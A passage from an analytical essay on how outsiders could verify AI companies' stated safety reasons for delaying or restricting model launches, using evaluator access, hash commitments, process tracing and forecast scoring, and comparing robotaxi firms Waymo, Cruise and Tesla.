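Even so, the delay is unlikely to be a complete invention. The October prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month, and Tech Trenches believes some real change occurred, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk. The prospectus is weaker evidence for the stated reason for the delay. NDTV reported that it gave the purpose as protecting the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. The essay, in the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, also gives improving the model's alignment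 as a main purpose. If both documents describe the same delay, the legal risk makes only the theft explanation more credible, and preventing theft also serves the company's commercial interests.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post gives a different reason to believe Anthropic, which is that it is making other sacrifices, including moving many researchers from capabilities to safety work. This is harder to fake than a date because the researchers who moved and the colleagues they left know what the new work is. Journalists found more than two dozen sources at Anthropic and OpenAI for a single article that month, so a large deception would probably leak. But staff could confirm that the company postponed a training run without knowing whether the deciding reason was safety, a late shipment of chips or an unfinished data set.

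Outside evaluators could check some of this. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic's research speed shows the value and limits of access. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, but METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly how much they are taking on trust. METR also reported that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, so publishing all of it would not have settled everything.

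A delay is easier to verify than the speed of research, because verifying it requires only two dated facts. When a company sets a training or release schedule, it could give the schedule to an evaluator and specify which test results would change it. The evaluator could later confirm that the date moved and that the results came first. If the schedule is too sensitive to share, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of it, a short code computed from the document that doesn't reveal its contents. Once the company released the document, outsiders could recompute the hash to confirm that the text hadn't been altered. A hash can't prove that the schedule was sincere, though, because a company that wanted credit for a delay could write down a date it never intended to meet.

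### Tracing one decision

When there are too few companies to compare, a researcher can study one decision closely using process tracing, which means working out what evidence each explanation would have left behind and then looking for it. The political scientist Stephen Van Evera named two of its tests. A hoop test looks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true, so an explanation that fails is probably wrong, but one that passes may still be wrong. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising if the explanation were false. Finding it is strong support, but failing to find it means little, since most true explanations don't leave such evidence.

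Some invented probabilities show why the tests work differently. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking an explanation is 50% likely:

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Belief after finding it | Belief after not finding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 60% | 61% | 11% |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 2% | 91% | 45% |

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to release Mythos only to partners is a good test case because it has at least three rival explanations. The company may have feared that criminals would use the model, it may have lacked the computing power to serve everyone, or the government may have pressed it to wait.

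If Anthropic restricted access to the model because it feared misuse, it must have known about the model's hacking ability beforehand. It did, since it announced thousands of newly found vulnerabilities on the same day as the restricted programme. If government pressure was the reason, officials must have applied it before 7 April. The first known American request to restrict a model before its launch went to OpenAI in June, so this explanation fails on the public record, though it could still hold if officials spoke to Anthropic privately in March. A shortage of computing power remains a possible explanation, because analysts described Anthropic's supply as limited at the time.

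The two remaining explanations, concern about misuse and the shortage of computing power, could both be true. A message from before the launch would confirm the misuse explanation if it showed that managers had enough computing power for a general release but refused it until the safeguards passed a named test. A release plan tied to the opening of a new data centre would confirm the shortage explanation, but neither document is public.

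The public evidence is weaker. Anthropic made broader access conditional on safeguards from the start, and chose many partners who could repair vulnerable software. A company that was only short of chips would have less reason to do either. But it might still have done both, since it had to choose some partners and citing safety would look better than citing a shortage. An observer might reasonably raise the probability that concern about misuse was the main reason for limiting access from 50% to about 70%, but not to 91%.

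Better evidence sometimes becomes public. The Slack warning about Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the press within three months, and the missed approval of Microsoft's GPT-4 test came out in 2024. Lawsuits and official investigations can force companies to hand over messages written before anyone knew the outcome. Such messages are more useful than later interviews, though managers who expect a lawsuit may write with one in mind.

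### Predictions made before a launch

An observer could keep hindsight out of a prediction by publishing, before the next launch, the probability that the developer will start with vetted users and the condition the forecast is based on. The observer would need to decide in advance how to classify hard cases, for instance by counting a launch as restricted only if the public waits at least seven days and the developer gives safety as a reason.

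A Brier score then measures how accurate the forecast was. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the developer restricts the launch and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who knows nothing about the launches and always says 50% scores 0.25. A forecaster who says 80% for ten launches, seven of which are restricted, averages 0.22, which is only slightly better.

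Rival explanations could compete in this way if a different forecaster used each one. They should also have to beat a simple rule, such as predicting that a company will do whatever it did last time. The launches of 2026 suggest that this rule would do fairly well for xAI and Alibaba and badly for OpenAI, which staged GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.2 Astra. With several major launches in a single month, a year of forecasts would produce enough results to be useful. The results would show which conditions predict companies' release decisions, but not whether those conditions cause them.

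### Driverless cars

A theory based on six AI developers should also hold for companies outside that group. Driverless-car companies are a suitable test because they too must decide how quickly to expose the public to a risky technology. They can start with a human supervisor, a few riders, a small area or slow roads, and expand as evidence comes in. They also leave better records than AI developers do. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one and general deployment, and the Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry paying passengers.

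Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, expanded its service slowly. It began as a Google project in 2009, opened driverless rides to the public around Phoenix in 2020, and kept a waiting list in San Francisco until June 2024. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo said publicly that its first 10 million autonomous miles took ten years. Most of those early miles had a human at the wheel and used immature technology, so the ten-year figure makes Waymo look more cautious than it was.

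Waymo has also withdrawn service when something went wrong. Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reports that Waymo started in San Antonio with a limited number of riders, recalled vehicles in May after floodwater swept one off a road, and said by October that it had fixed the problem. In November the California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" after its cars entered construction zones. Waymo then went further than California could have required and stopped freeway rides in every American market, according to Asianet Newsable's *Zero To Sixty*.

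Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, moved faster and failed. On 10 August 2023 the Public Utilities Commission let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Within days a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet in the city. Cruise kept expanding elsewhere, including in Houston. On 2 October another driver's car struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024.

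Tesla's robotaxi service began in June 2025 with 10 to 12 supervised cars, Kothari reports. The Texas registry listed 42 Tesla vehicles in late May 2026 and 1,302 on 10 November, five more than Waymo, according to Teslarati's *Tesla overtakes Waymo in Texas as Robotaxi fleet performs shock flip* (2026). Registered cars don't necessarily carry passengers, so the increase may partly reflect how much Tesla hopes to expand. Tesla published no safety criterion for expanding the fleet, and the claim that its driverless taxis have caused no injuries comes from the company itself.

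Commercial incentives would have predicted the order of Waymo, Cruise and Tesla fairly well. Alphabet funded Waymo through many years of little revenue, and Waymo had the lead. Cruise and Tesla were behind, and the race models predict less caution from companies that are behind. General Motors had told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by 2030, and Musk's pay package at Tesla includes a target of one million robotaxis in operation.

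Regulation is a better predictor of where robotaxi companies expand than of how carefully they do it. Kara Kockelman, an engineer at the University of Texas who studies autonomous vehicles, told Texas Public Radio that Waymo and Tesla started offering rides in Austin because of the state's permissive rules and the city's openness to new technology. Most of Tesla's robotaxis run in Texas and Florida, where restrictions are lighter than in most states. But Waymo and Cruise received the same permission in San Francisco at the same meeting and fared very differently afterwards.

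Another weakness of using rules as a predictor is that companies help to set them, as Nevada's records show. On 19 August, Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla asked Nevada for 5,000 Vegas robotaxis and got 10* that Tesla had permission for only ten cars, with a speed limit of 45 mph and no airport pickups. The next day the Nevada Transportation Authority (2026) approved up to 5,000 Tesla vehicles for the first 12 months, and up to 1,000 for Waymo. Tesla, the less experienced company, got the higher limit, which was exactly the number it had asked for. The cap therefore seems to reflect Tesla's ambitions at least as much as the regulator's caution.

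Corporate structure would have misled an observer comparing Waymo and Cruise. Both were subsidiaries of large, rich public companies that could replace their managers or cut off their money, so the observer would have expected them to behave similarly. General Motors did use its power over Cruise, but only after the accident, and it ended the service instead of slowing its growth.

Leadership looks like a more convincing explanation, but much of the evidence for it comes from people who already knew the outcome. For example, a law firm that Cruise hired after the accident blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators. Waymo is more informative because it replaced its chief executive in 2021 and still expanded gradually, so its caution evidently didn't depend on one person.

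These companies aren't fully independent cases, since Alphabet owns both Google and Waymo, and Musk runs both xAI and Tesla. The overlap still makes it possible to compare one leader's choices across products. Musk launched Grok 4 to every paying customer with no restricted stage, and he started Tesla's robotaxi service with about a dozen supervised cars. The difference may come from the product. When a car kills someone, the victim and the car's owner are easy to identify, and a state can revoke the permit, while a chatbot's harm is harder to trace to the company that made it. Tesla also has to build each car, so a robotaxi service must start with a small fleet, but that doesn't explain why Tesla put supervisors in the first cars.

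Regulators could also catch a company that hid something. Federal rules required Cruise to report the October accident, but its first reports left out that the car had dragged the woman. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration found the omission, and in September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million and accept closer supervision. The agency could compare the reports with video from the car, whereas no regulator has a comparable record of why an AI developer delayed a model.
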